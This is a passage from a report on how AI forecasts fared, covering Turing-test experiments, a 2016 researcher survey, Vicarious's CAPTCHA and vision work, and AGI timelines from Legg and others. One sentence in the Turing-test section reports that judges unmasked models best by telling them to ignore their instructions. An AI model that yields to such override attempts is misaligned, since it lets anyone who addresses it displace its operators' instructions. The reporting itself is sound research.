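Turing's forecast came true first. *Who are you?* describes a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, they guessed correctly only 60% of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) allowed the full five minutes. People judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, so they identified it correctly only 46% of the time, well below the 70% limit in Turing's forecast. GPT-4 was still less convincing than real people, who were judged to be human 67% of the time.

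In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) made the test harder by having each questioner talk to a person and a program at once and then choose which was human. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, who took turns asking and answering questions over eight rounds. They analysed 1,023 games.

The result depended heavily on the models' instructions. Jones and Bergen told the models to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and usually answers in fewer than five words. With this persona, questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. When they told the models only to convince the questioner that they were human, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Questioners chose GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model tested without the persona, 21% of the time. They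 chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, partly because some thought an AI would never be so rude.

This was an impressive result, but it would not win Kurzweil his bet.

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Time with each candidate | Two hours | Five minutes, shared between both |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and online workers |
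| Human competitors | Three | One |
| Verdict | Human or machine for each candidate, plus a ranking | Which of two is human |
| Standard | Two of three judges, and a median rank at least equal to two people's | Questioners do no better than chance |

The bet allows personas with invented life stories, but the length of the interview would make them harder to maintain. The typical game contained eight messages, and a two-hour interview at the same pace would contain more than 200. A shy teenager who gives five-word answers is believable in a short game but would be hard to keep up for two hours.

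The result also depends on the judges. Questioners made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that a program that fools many ordinary people might not fool a trained judge. Jones and Bergen found no clear advantage for people who study language models or use chatbots every day, but daily use doesn't teach people how to expose a machine. A committee with Kapor on it would presumably look for judges who had practised doing so.

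The study appeared in PNAS on 19 May 2026. GPT-5 also passed a version of the test, according to Popular AI (*AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, 2026). The published study also includes 15-minute conversations (UC San Diego, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*), which are still an eighth of the length the bet requires.

Kurzweil may well win anyway. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave him an 85% chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). On a related question about a long test with well-informed, hostile judges, the median forecast was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

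Kurzweil's bet can settle only whether a computer passed one version of the Turing test. A win wouldn't prove that his date for human-level AI was right. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes people who think language models have passed the test and are intelligent, people who think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed.

### Language tasks in the 2016 survey

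Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 about many language tasks. Between 27 and 47 people answered each question below, and each date is their median estimate of when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

| Task | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions from the internet better than an expert | Mid-2023 | Late |
| Translate most texts, in popular languages, like a fluent amateur | Mid-2024 | About on time |
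| Write a short sorting program in Python from a description and examples | Mid-2024 | Early, about 2021 |
| Run telephone banking as well as human operators | Mid-2024 | Late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | Early, about 2023 |
| Answer well when no answer is certain, such as what causes the demographic transition | Mid-2026 | Early, about 2023 |
| Translate a newly found language from one text with a parallel version | Early 2033 | Open |
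| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | Open |

The essay is the clearest case of a task that AI managed earlier than predicted. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the American Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays and is harder than ordinary school work. GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on the two English exams in the same series, but the survey had asked about history.

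Machines took longer to answer the factual questions reliably, although these look much easier. OpenAI tested its models on thousands of short questions with a single right answer, and GPT-4o got about 38% right from memory. With a web search, it got 90% in March 2025. A person OpenAI hired to check a sample of the questions agreed with the official answer 94% of the time. Almost two years after the survey's date, the model was still slightly behind a careful checker who was not an expert on each topic.

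Automated telephone banking was late too. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. It reversed the decision in August, after the staff's union complained that calls were increasing, and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed. This suggests that machines were not matching human operators a year after the median date, though one bank's mistake doesn't show that no bot could do the job.

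Translation is harder to judge because a "fluent amateur" is a vague standard. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not built specifically for translation, was among the best systems for nine of the 11 language pairs in a major contest in 2024. The organisers still wrote that machine translation was "not solved yet", but they had professional quality in mind, a much higher standard than the survey's.

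AI may also be able to translate a newly found language earlier than predicted. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The survey's task is harder because it doesn't include a grammar book.

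Of the six tasks due by mid-2026, three came early, one was about on time and two were late, which is roughly what good median forecasts should produce. But the respondents got the order wrong. They expected machines to look up facts before they could write essays or discuss open questions. Instead, machines learned to write fluent essays first, and those essays still contained factual errors.

### One method behind many results

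Language models learn by predicting text, either a hidden word or the next word in a passage. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton argued in 2011 that good enough prediction would require understanding, but their network learned from only about 100 megabytes of text. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 5,000 times as much.

A Winograd schema shows how prediction alone can solve a problem that nobody trained the model to solve. Replace "it" with each candidate and ask the model which sentence is more probable:

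- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because *the trophy* is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because *the suitcase* is too large.

The first is more probable, so the answer is the trophy. OpenAI's GPT-2 got 71% of the schemas right in 2019 without training on any. The much larger GPT-3 got 88% right a year later, nearly as many as the 2019 program that had trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

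Text prediction also produced the other sudden gains of 2019. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Within about a year, researchers had used BERT or closely related models to score over 90% on both schemas and Aristo's science questions, and 185 out of 200 on the English paper on which the Todai Robot had done poorly. For years they had treated these as three separate problems and written different software for each.

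A survey that asks about each task separately can easily miss the chance that many arrive together. Suppose ten tasks each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. If they are independent, the chance that at least eight arrive is about 5%. If all ten depend on whether a single method works, that chance is 50%. Forecasters could estimate the probability of each task correctly and still be badly surprised by how many arrived together.

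Even people who knew the method well could not tell which tasks it would make possible. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls regularly as the model grows. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, provided the model and its training data grow in step. But nobody can tell from an 11% drop in prediction error whether the model can now write a good essay.

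The survey's biggest misses were on tasks that seemed to need deep thought. Its respondents gave a median date of 2050 for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model with further training in mathematics had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. The company marked its own model's work, but the margin is large, and the result came about 25 years before the median date.

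### Where people are still better

Some researchers think that language models have already reached human level. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* describes an early 2026 article in Nature that argues for this, citing GPT-4.5's 73% in a Turing test, gold-medal results in mathematics and readers' preference for AI writing over that of professional authors. It contrasts the article with a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough for human-level AI. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Nature article doesn't require a machine to do everything people do.

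People are still more convincing as humans than AI systems are, at least in some settings. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation, word association and describing pictures. As the title indicates, the gap had narrowed by October 2026, but the paper did not call it closed.

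Language models also do worse in long conversations, which bears directly on Kurzweil's bet. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or a piece at a time. Scores fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. The models often guessed too early at what the user wanted and then stuck to the guess, where a person would more naturally ask. Newer models may do better, and the study did not test people.

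AI assistants are also still unreliable about facts. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists checked about 3,000 answers about the news from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. That rate would be too high for a newspaper, though the study used free versions of the assistants and did not compare them with people.

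Models can also miss jokes that depend on how a word sounds or on its second meaning. For *Pun Unintended* (2025), Zangari and colleagues replaced the key word in puns so that the joke no longer worked. The models often still called the sentence a pun, presumably because it looked like one. Levesque designed his trophy and suitcase question to catch a similar failure, since changing a single word in it should change the answer.

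The gap is widest in languages with little written text. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests physical common sense in more than 100 languages and dialects, using questions with two possible answers. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some less-used languages.

Finnish, with about five million speakers, seems to have enough training data. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model passed a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026, but only 36 people completed the experiment. If each gave one verdict and half were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 34% to 66%.

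This gap exists partly because models need far more text than people do to learn a language. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model that did about as well as real people in Jones and Bergen's experiment, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. A child has usually met fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model needed more than 100,000 times as much text. English has enough text to train a model this way, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages do not.

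## Vicarious: from a five-year vision goal to its sale in 2022

Vicarious spent more than a decade trying to build a machine that, like a child, could learn to read and recognise things from far fewer examples than a deep network needs. Its founders, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, talked about dates more often than most of their rivals, so we can follow the company's forecasts from its launch to its sale.

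### From a five-year goal to CAPTCHAs

When Vicarious launched in February 2011, it set itself a five-year goal of recognising objects as well as any human, but gave no date for general intelligence. In August 2012 George estimated that a human-like recognition system was three to four years away, according to a GigaOM report copied by the blog innhotep. 33rd Square's *Peter Thiel Backing AI Startup Venture* (2012) reproduces other paragraphs of the report. His estimate put the system between August 2015 and August 2016, a range centred on the original deadline of February 2016, so the forecast had not slipped after 18 months of work.

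The recognition system was also going to be the company's first product. In its 2012 funding announcement, Good Ventures wrote that Vicarious had already developed software that interpreted photographs and videos "in a manner similar to humans". That could describe a program that worked like a person but made many more mistakes, though a hasty reader might have thought that Vicarious had reached its goal four years early.

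In October 2013 Vicarious (2013) announced that its algorithms could "reliably solve" modern CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs, with success rates of up to 90%. A CAPTCHA counts as broken at a success rate of just 1%, because a spammer's program can keep trying. Phoenix called the result "just a sanity check", according to Gizmodo. Vicarious planned to connect its vision system to robots, and the benchmark would then be something like "Preparing a meal in an arbitrary kitchen". Phoenix also said he did not expect the company to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

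Vicarious supported its claim with a video and published no paper. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had heard about 50 such claims in ten years. He told Scientific American that it was hard to tell how much better Vicarious's technology was than other work. Nils Nilsson, who had taught George when George was a doctoral student, thought it was probably "a pretty good advance" but wanted to know more. Yann LeCun pointed out that other groups with impressive brain-inspired vision systems had published their results and used benchmarks, so people could compare the systems.

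George replied that publishing was constraining because researchers end up planning a year ahead, towards the next paper. Phoenix didn't want to give spammers ideas. These are decent reasons to keep a method secret, but they don't explain the lack of a benchmark score. Vicarious could have reported how well its program did on a public collection of photographs while revealing very little about how the program worked.

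### What Vicarious said when the deadline passed

Vicarious seems not to have said in February 2016 whether it had met its goal. The long ZDNet report of March 2016 doesn't mention the goal. It says that the company measured its progress partly with its own data and tests, including tests of object recognition, and did not routinely disclose the results. It gives 2031 as the year Vicarious might launch its first full product.

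A month later, High (2016) interviewed Phoenix for *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*. Phoenix complained that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. He said Vicarious wanted a program that would learn the same concepts and abilities as a person if it had the same sensory experiences from birth to adulthood. Such a program would have to see as well as people do, but his definition has no separate test for vision and no date.

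In October 2017, Vicarious came closest to saying whether it had met its goal. Its *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) admits that the company was "still far from" detecting the letter A with human fluidity. Letters are a small part of what people can recognise, so Vicarious had in effect conceded, 20 months after the deadline, that it had missed the goal.

### How the recursive cortical network works

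Vicarious named its program the recursive cortical network, after the brain's cortex. It is a generative model, which means it can produce images. It reads a picture by searching for the letters or objects that best explain the pixels.

The network represents outlines and surfaces separately. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, a later paper on the network, describes the outline part as a stack of layers that alternate between features and pools. A feature is a part, such as a corner, that is either present or absent. A pool is a set of variants of that part, for example the same corner slightly further left or slightly tilted, and the network picks one of them. Short edges make up the corner, and a whole letter A is at the top of the stack. Because the pools allow for variants, the network can still recognize an A that is stretched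 or leaning.

The network has sideways links between neighbouring pools, which keep their selections consistent. When one piece of a stroke shifts left, the next piece must shift left too. Without these links, the pools would let every piece of a letter shift independently, and the crossbar of an A might drift away from its legs.

A separate grid of patches holds the colour and texture of each surface. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike unless an outline runs between them. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) say in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* that they took this division from the visual cortex, where some columns of cells respond mainly to edges and others to patches of surface. People can recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one because they already know the shape. A program that learns ten shapes and ten materials separately has 20 things to learn, rather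 than 100 combinations.

The network passes guesses up and down its layers. On the way up, it uses edges to guess parts and parts to guess letters. These local guesses can be wrong. If the letters "un" run together, for instance, three of their four upright strokes may look like an "m". On the way down, the network predicts which edges the picture should contain for each guessed letter. An "m" leaves one stroke unexplained, but "u" and "n" account for all four, so the network drops the "m". Statisticians call this "explaining away", because strokes that are already well explained stop counting as evidence for anything else.

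The same process deals with overlapping letters. George told WGBH (2017) that the program can work out that part of an A is missing because it is behind a B. The gap then doesn't count against reading the letter as an A. He said a standard deep network would have trouble with the overlap unless it had been trained on examples of it.

The network repeats these passes until it settles on one explanation for the whole image. That explanation isn't guaranteed to be even roughly right, because the connections form loops and a guess can return as apparent evidence for itself. George and his colleagues found that the order of the messages matters a great deal, and they used the visual cortex as a guide to a good order. In the *Dileep George* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, George describes an experiment with a textured triangle on a textured background. The brain cells settled on the triangle's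 edges first, then filled in its surface from the edges inwards.

The program needs few examples because it starts with assumptions about outlines, surfaces and overlaps that a standard deep network has to learn from data. It does badly when those assumptions are false. George said in Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* that it would be very difficult to train the program to understand QR codes, the square patterns that phones scan, which people can't read either. A convolutional network, the type of deep network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, can learn to classify QR codes and even patterns of random noise.

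### What the 2017 paper showed

Four years after the CAPTCHA announcement, George, in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, published the method with 11 colleagues in the journal Science. A single model, trained on five examples of each character, got these results:

| Type of CAPTCHA | Solved |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (Google) | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
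| PayPal | 57.1% |

These rates are far above the 1% needed to break a CAPTCHA, but people solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. If each puzzle had eight letters and mistakes were independent, the program would misread about one letter in 20 and people about one in 60.

The company reached 90% only when it tuned a model to one particular style. The 2013 announcement's claim of "up to 90%" was therefore accurate, but readers could easily have mistaken this best case for the typical one, so Nilsson and von Ahn were right to want more detail.

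The program's main advantage was that it needed little training data. On a test of reading text in photographs, it did better than deep networks while using about 300 times less training data. On CAPTCHAs, a convolutional network needed a training set 50,000 times larger, according to a passage from the paper that Simanaitis Says (2017) quotes. The convolutional network also did much worse when the letters were slightly further apart than in its training images, while Vicarious's program was barely affected. Vicarious made the test images for that comparison itself.

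Deep networks were still more accurate when they had enough data. Within months of Vicarious's 2013 announcement, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest type of reCAPTCHA with a convolutional network. Stark, Hazırbaş and Triebel later described that network as a successful approach to CAPTCHAs whose letters programs could not easily separate. Google and others had retired text CAPTCHAs by 2017 because computers could solve them after seeing enough examples.

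Examples of CAPTCHAs also take almost no effort to produce, since a program makes them. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reports that networks trained on artificial CAPTCHAs were fast and extremely accurate, but brittle. The researchers made them more robust by improving the program that generated the training images. This approach achieves much of what Vicarious wanted with little effort, at least for puzzles that a computer can generate. Realistic pictures of everything in a kitchen are much harder to generate.

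Brenden Lake of New York University, who worked on similar problems but was not involved in the paper, thought it showed that ideas from neuroscience and cognitive science could make learning programs more powerful. George called it "definitely a small step". He told Axios that much more work was needed before systems like his could do what deep learning already did well.

### Robots, $250 million and a sale

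By November 2017 Vicarious was using the network to help robots see and handle objects, according to The World (2017). A program that learns from few examples suited this work, because a warehouse may get new products every week and photographing each one thousands of times would be impractical.

Phoenix explained the problem to Knowledge at Wharton using the example of a robot making a sandwich. Engineers normally program a robot arm with a list of positions, so if someone bumps the bread a couple of inches to the left, the robot spreads peanut butter on the table. Vicarious wanted to sell software that would let the robot see where the bread was. It planned to start in factories and warehouses, where objects are predictable and the surroundings are well controlled, and move into homes later.

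Factory work was far from the 2013 benchmark, which was hard because it called for an arbitrary kitchen. Factories are attractive because very little in them is arbitrary. Phoenix admitted that no robot could yet make him a sandwich.

The company still said it was aiming for human-level AI, which its home page lists as the final goal, after industrial applications and general-purpose robots. The page names the postal-equipment company Pitney Bowes as a customer and gives total funding of more than $250 million. Phoenix had put the announced total at about $130 million when Vicarious was preparing its first pilot tests, so nearly half of the money probably came after the turn to robots.

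In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious. By then Vicarious was selling complete robot systems for jobs such as picking, packing and stacking goods on pallets, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. The deal in effect separated the robot business from the search for general intelligence. Phoenix went to Intrinsic with a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff. George and a smaller group joined DeepMind's researchers, 12 years after the founders of Vicarious and DeepMind had discussed working together.

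### Scoring the statements

| Statement | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011: recognise objects as well as any human within five years | February 2016 | Missed |
| 2012: human-like recognition system in three to four years | August 2015 to August 2016 | Missed |
| 2013: up to 90% on CAPTCHAs | Already achieved | True for models tuned to one style |
| 2013: no full AI from Vicarious before 2028 | End of 2027 | Correct by default, since the company was sold |
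| 2016: first full product perhaps in 2031 | 2031 | Far too late, if robot systems count |

The forecasts for the first product varied widely. In 2012 it was to be an object recognition system, due in 2015 or 2016. By March 2016 the product might take until 2031, but within about two years Phoenix was planning pilot tests. This must be partly because "product" meant different things. ZDNet was probably referring to something close to general AI, and Phoenix told its reporter that useful pieces would appear sooner.

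Vicarious deserves little credit for the 2028 forecast, because a company that stopped operating independently in 2022 could hardly demonstrate full AI before 2028. If we read the statement as a forecast for the whole field, it will be wrong if no one demonstrates full AI by the end of 2027.

It also fits badly with the goal for vision, because George claimed that solving vision in general would produce general AI. If that claim and the 2028 forecast were both right, nobody at Vicarious should have expected to solve vision in general by 2016. In 2017 the company endorsed the view that even reading letters as flexibly as people do would require "full-scale artificial intelligence". This weakens the possible defence that recognising objects is only part of vision, since by that standard the five-year goal was nearly as hard as the one for which the company had declined to give a date.

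The business result is harder to judge. Vicarious found customers and a buyer, which many start-ups never do, but ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) reports that the parties did not disclose the price. Investors had put in about $250 million, and as a group they lost money if the company sold for less. Patient backers had hoped for many times their stake, and a sale at that price would probably have attracted more attention. The company failed in its attempt to build human-level AI, though its researchers could continue at DeepMind.

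### Wrong method or wrong date?

If the goal was to match people on a fixed list of categories like ImageNet's, deep learning met it by the date Vicarious gave, but Vicarious's own method, the recursive cortical network, did not.

"As well as any human" and George's remarks about vision in general suggest the harder goal of recognising ordinary objects anywhere, from any angle. If so, the date was wrong whatever method the company chose, since the best deep networks of the time still had trouble with overturned chairs.

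Vicarious's choice of method was reasonable in 2011, when hand-designed features were still winning the ImageNet contest. It looked worse after October 2012, and by 2013 Vicarious was presenting itself as an alternative to deep learning. But switching to deep learning might not have saved the company. It had about 30 people in 2016, and it would have been competing with Google and Facebook at a method that works best with large amounts of data and computing power. A small company had good reason to look for a method that needed less of both.

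In 2020, George and his colleagues also predicted that single models for many visual tasks might lose to specialised programs at first but were "likely to win out" in the long run, because they learn from less data and cope better with unfamiliar situations. They were right that general models would do well. One model can now name an object, read a label and answer questions about a photograph without separate training for each. But the leading models are deep networks trained on enormous collections of pictures and text, the approach Vicarious had hoped to avoid. Once a company has paid for that training, its model can often learn a new object from one picture, so a data-efficient program loses much of its advantage.

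Vicarious's criticism of deep learning has held up better than the alternative it proposed. George's team wanted a single vision model to handle tasks such as tracing a curve without special training. Chen and colleagues found that in January 2026 the leading models still had trouble following one line through a tangle.

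## How other companies' predictions of general intelligence fared

Vicarious missed its five-year goal for vision, and its founders sold the company before the date of its longer forecast. Other companies that wanted to build general intelligence also gave dates, starting with a ten-year plan from 1984. The table lists the main claims in shortened form. The "test" is what the speaker said, or clearly implied, would count as success.

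| Company | Speaker | Year | Claim | Deadline | Test | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, later Cycorp | Douglas Lenat | 1984 | Ten years to give a program everyday knowledge | 1994 | It can go on learning by reading | Missed |
| Novamente | Ben Goertzel | 2006 | "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", if people really tried | 2016 | None stated | Missed, unless people didn't really try |
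| Adaptive AI | Peter Voss | 2009 | Human-level AI in about eight years | 2017 | None stated | Missed |
| DeepMind | Shane Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI: mean 2028, mode 2025 | None (90% range about 2020 to 2040) | None stated | Open |
| DeepMind | Shane Legg | 2011 | "Proto-AGI" within eight years | End of 2019 | Basic learned vision, sound, movement and language in one system | Missed by two to five years |
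| Facebook | Mark Zuckerberg | 2016 | Possible to beat people at seeing, hearing and language in five to ten years | April 2026 | None stated | Vision missed, hearing unproven, language partly met |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | 2017 | Machines beat people at everything around 2030 to 2040 | 2040 | None stated | Open |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | None stated | Missed |
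| Tesla | Elon Musk | 2022 | AGI by 2029 | End of 2029 | None stated | Open |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person within two years | April 2026 | None stated | Missed |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2025 | An automated AI "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI's own measurements | Met, by those measurements |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None independent of OpenAI | Open |
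| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | 2030 | All the mental abilities people have | Open |

### Cyc and Webmind

Douglas Lenat planned Cyc as a ten-year project to write down, in formal logic, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. He hoped that a program with enough of this knowledge could learn the rest by reading. Goertzel (2001) wrote in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that Cyc, by then 17 years old and owned by a company called Cycorp, had produced no thinking program and no popular product, "just a very big database of knowledge". Goertzel was a rival, but he was right that Cyc had missed its goal. Language models did eventually pick up a great deal of everyday knowledge by reading, about 25 years after Lenat's deadline and without a hand-written database to start from.

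Goertzel wrote his essay a week after his company, Webmind, closed. He had started it in New York in the late 1990s to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". He admits that this took longer than he first projected, but doesn't give the original date. He writes that the business would have done well with a program that could converse like a person "after a year of work, in early 1999", which suggests that he had hoped for something like that.

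The essay is a rare inside account of how such a forecast gets pushed back. In 1999 the team had separate modules for reasoning, language, learning and feelings, and thought they were very close to real intelligence. Then the program grew so complex that they had to rewrite its core. They also found that it couldn't learn language just by extracting patterns from text, and later that it would need to be taught through experience, like a baby. By the end of 2000 they had written nearly all the code for this and again believed they were close. Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, combined all the modules, but it was hundreds of times too slow to teach and had hundreds of settings to tune.

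Bengio's image of a climber who sees the next hill only near the top of the last one fits this history well. Even after the bankruptcy, Goertzel called the program three-quarters finished. He had begun coding it in April 1997, so at the same pace the last quarter would have taken another 16 months. But to know that it was three-quarters finished, he had to know the total amount of work, which he had already misjudged several times.

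It also wasn't clear what would count as finishing the software. One early investor, considering whether it would work, asked, "What does 'work' mean?" He was sure it would do something interesting, which was a much safer prediction than Goertzel's.

Goertzel, by then at Novamente, made another prediction in a 2006 talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself far beyond human ability. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that three years later he said he had seven years left, with the caveat that his original estimate was ten years "if we really tried". IFLScience reports that he later thought superintelligent AI might arrive by 2029, which it called a "ginormous" if.

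Goertzel's 2006 caveat makes his forecast almost impossible to refute. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish timelines from plans, which claim that a particular effort will succeed if someone makes it. Goertzel's ten-year forecast was a plan, although its title gave a timeline. Spending on his approach never came close to what companies later spent on deep learning, so he could say that nobody tried. But readers who wanted to know what the world would look like in 2016 also needed a forecast of how much effort people would make.

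### Three smaller companies

Peter Voss, founder of the small company Adaptive AI, reportedly said in 2009 that human-level AI was about eight years away. He was among the most optimistic people in the field, and his prediction was wrong by at least nine years. He also had a product to sell, but that doesn't show whether he believed the date.

Numenta and GoodAI are better known for their methods than for any predicted date. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot, founded Numenta in 2005 with two partners. One of them, Dileep George, later left and started Vicarious. Numenta studied the brain's neocortex to build machines on the same principles. By 2023 it was selling software that ran other people's language models more cheaply. Marek Rosa, a video-game developer in Prague, founded GoodAI in 2014 to develop general AI "as fast as possible", which gave no date that could be checked. GoodAI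 later used language models to control the characters in a game.

Both companies ended up building on other people's work in deep learning. This change of course is nearly useless as evidence about forecasting, because neither company had committed to a result by a certain year, though it may have been sensible from an investor's point of view.

### Legg's curve

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote on the last day of 2011 that he was leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal distribution has a short early tail and a long late one, which suits a wait that can't be negative but might be very long.

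Legg published only the mean and the mode, but the rest of the curve follows from them by arithmetic. If σ measures the spread, a log-normal distribution has

mean / mode = exp(1.5σ²)

The mean wait from 2011 is 17 years and the mode is 14. Their ratio is 1.214, so σ is about 0.36. Dividing the mean by exp(σ²/2) gives a median of about 16 years, or 2027. There is a 90% chance of arrival between 2020 and 2040, a wait of about 9 to 29 years.

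Legg had also answered Alexander Kruel's questions in 2011. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Those dates were 7, 17 and 39 years away, which is also close to log-normal, since 17 is about 2.4 times 7 and 39 is about 2.3 times 17. But this curve is much wider than the one from December, which has its 10% and 90% points at about 2021 and 2036.

He probably hadn't changed his mind much within a year. People find it hard to distinguish intuitively between a forecast with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025 and one with a mean of 2032 and a mode of 2022, which is roughly what his answers to Kruel imply. The width of his forecast changed much more than its centre, so we should not take the 90% range too literally.

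Legg had reached similar dates in 2009. Al Fin reports in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that he then expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. He argued partly that computers performing 10^18 calculations a second would be commonplace by 2020, so hardware would no longer be the obstacle. No supercomputer passed that speed on the standard measure until 2022, and such machines are still rare.

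Legg's guess about software was better. He thought that within ten years researchers would develop learned generative models powerful enough to play the part of the cortex in an AGI. That comparison is too vague to score, but by 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, a generative model trained on text. Al Fin had argued that human intelligence was not algorithmic, and that the "curse" of searching for algorithms made optimistic forecasts likely to fail. The forecasts for 2020 did fail, but the progress that followed came from algorithms running on faster machines.

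### How to score a distribution

People usually shorten Legg's forecast to a single number. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* correctly gives his 2009 prediction as a mean, 2028 "in expectation". *Shane Legg’s Vision* (Losey, 2023) reports that Legg had affirmed an earlier prediction of a 50% chance by 2028, which matches what he told Kruel. On the December curve, the chance by 2028 is 57%, because the long late tail pulls the mean past the median. The difference between 50% and 57% matters little, but Losey's title goes further and says AGI is "likely" by 2028.

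AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry on an anonymous website that tracks AI predictions, makes a more serious mistake. It lists 2018 as Legg's predicted date for human-level AI and marks the forecast as incorrect because that year passed without it. But Legg had told Kruel that the chance by 2018 was 10%, so he expected it not to happen by then. The December curve puts the chance at about 1%. His 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, which is very good.

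Anyone who publishes an honest range would be judged wrong by the same mistaken reasoning. A forecaster with a wide distribution has to give some chance to early years, and the event can first happen in at most one of them. On the December curve, the chance of human-level AI existing by late 2026 was about 43%, so its absence is no surprise.

The outcome in 2028 won't show much about the quality of Legg's forecast either. His widely quoted estimate for that year is 50%, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The December curve gave only about a 5% chance that there would still be no human-level AI by 2040, so if there is none by then, it will be reasonable to say that Legg was badly wrong.

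Legg's forecast has hardly moved. In an interview around the end of 2025, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises, he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. That is more optimistic than the December curve implies. Someone who had started with that curve and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025 would have given it a 33% chance by 2028, with a median of about 2030. Either progress in AI had encouraged Legg, or he was now forecasting something easier.

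The second explanation is quite possible. Minimal AGI, as Legg now defines it, can do the mental tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, covers the whole range of human ability, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. If the forecast he made in 2011 was about minimal AGI, it hasn't changed, but if it was about full AGI, he now expects it several years later than he did then.

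He now has a test for the minimal version, which he did not have in 2011. The system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. The test is so demanding that GPT-6 Astra might fail it just for being unable to count the rings of one colour in a picture. Because the search takes months, a machine built at the end of 2028 could not pass until 2029.

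### The proto-AGI that was due in 2019

Legg's other forecast of December 2011 is easier to judge. He expected to see, within eight years, an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language abilities, essentially all of them learned rather than programmed in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

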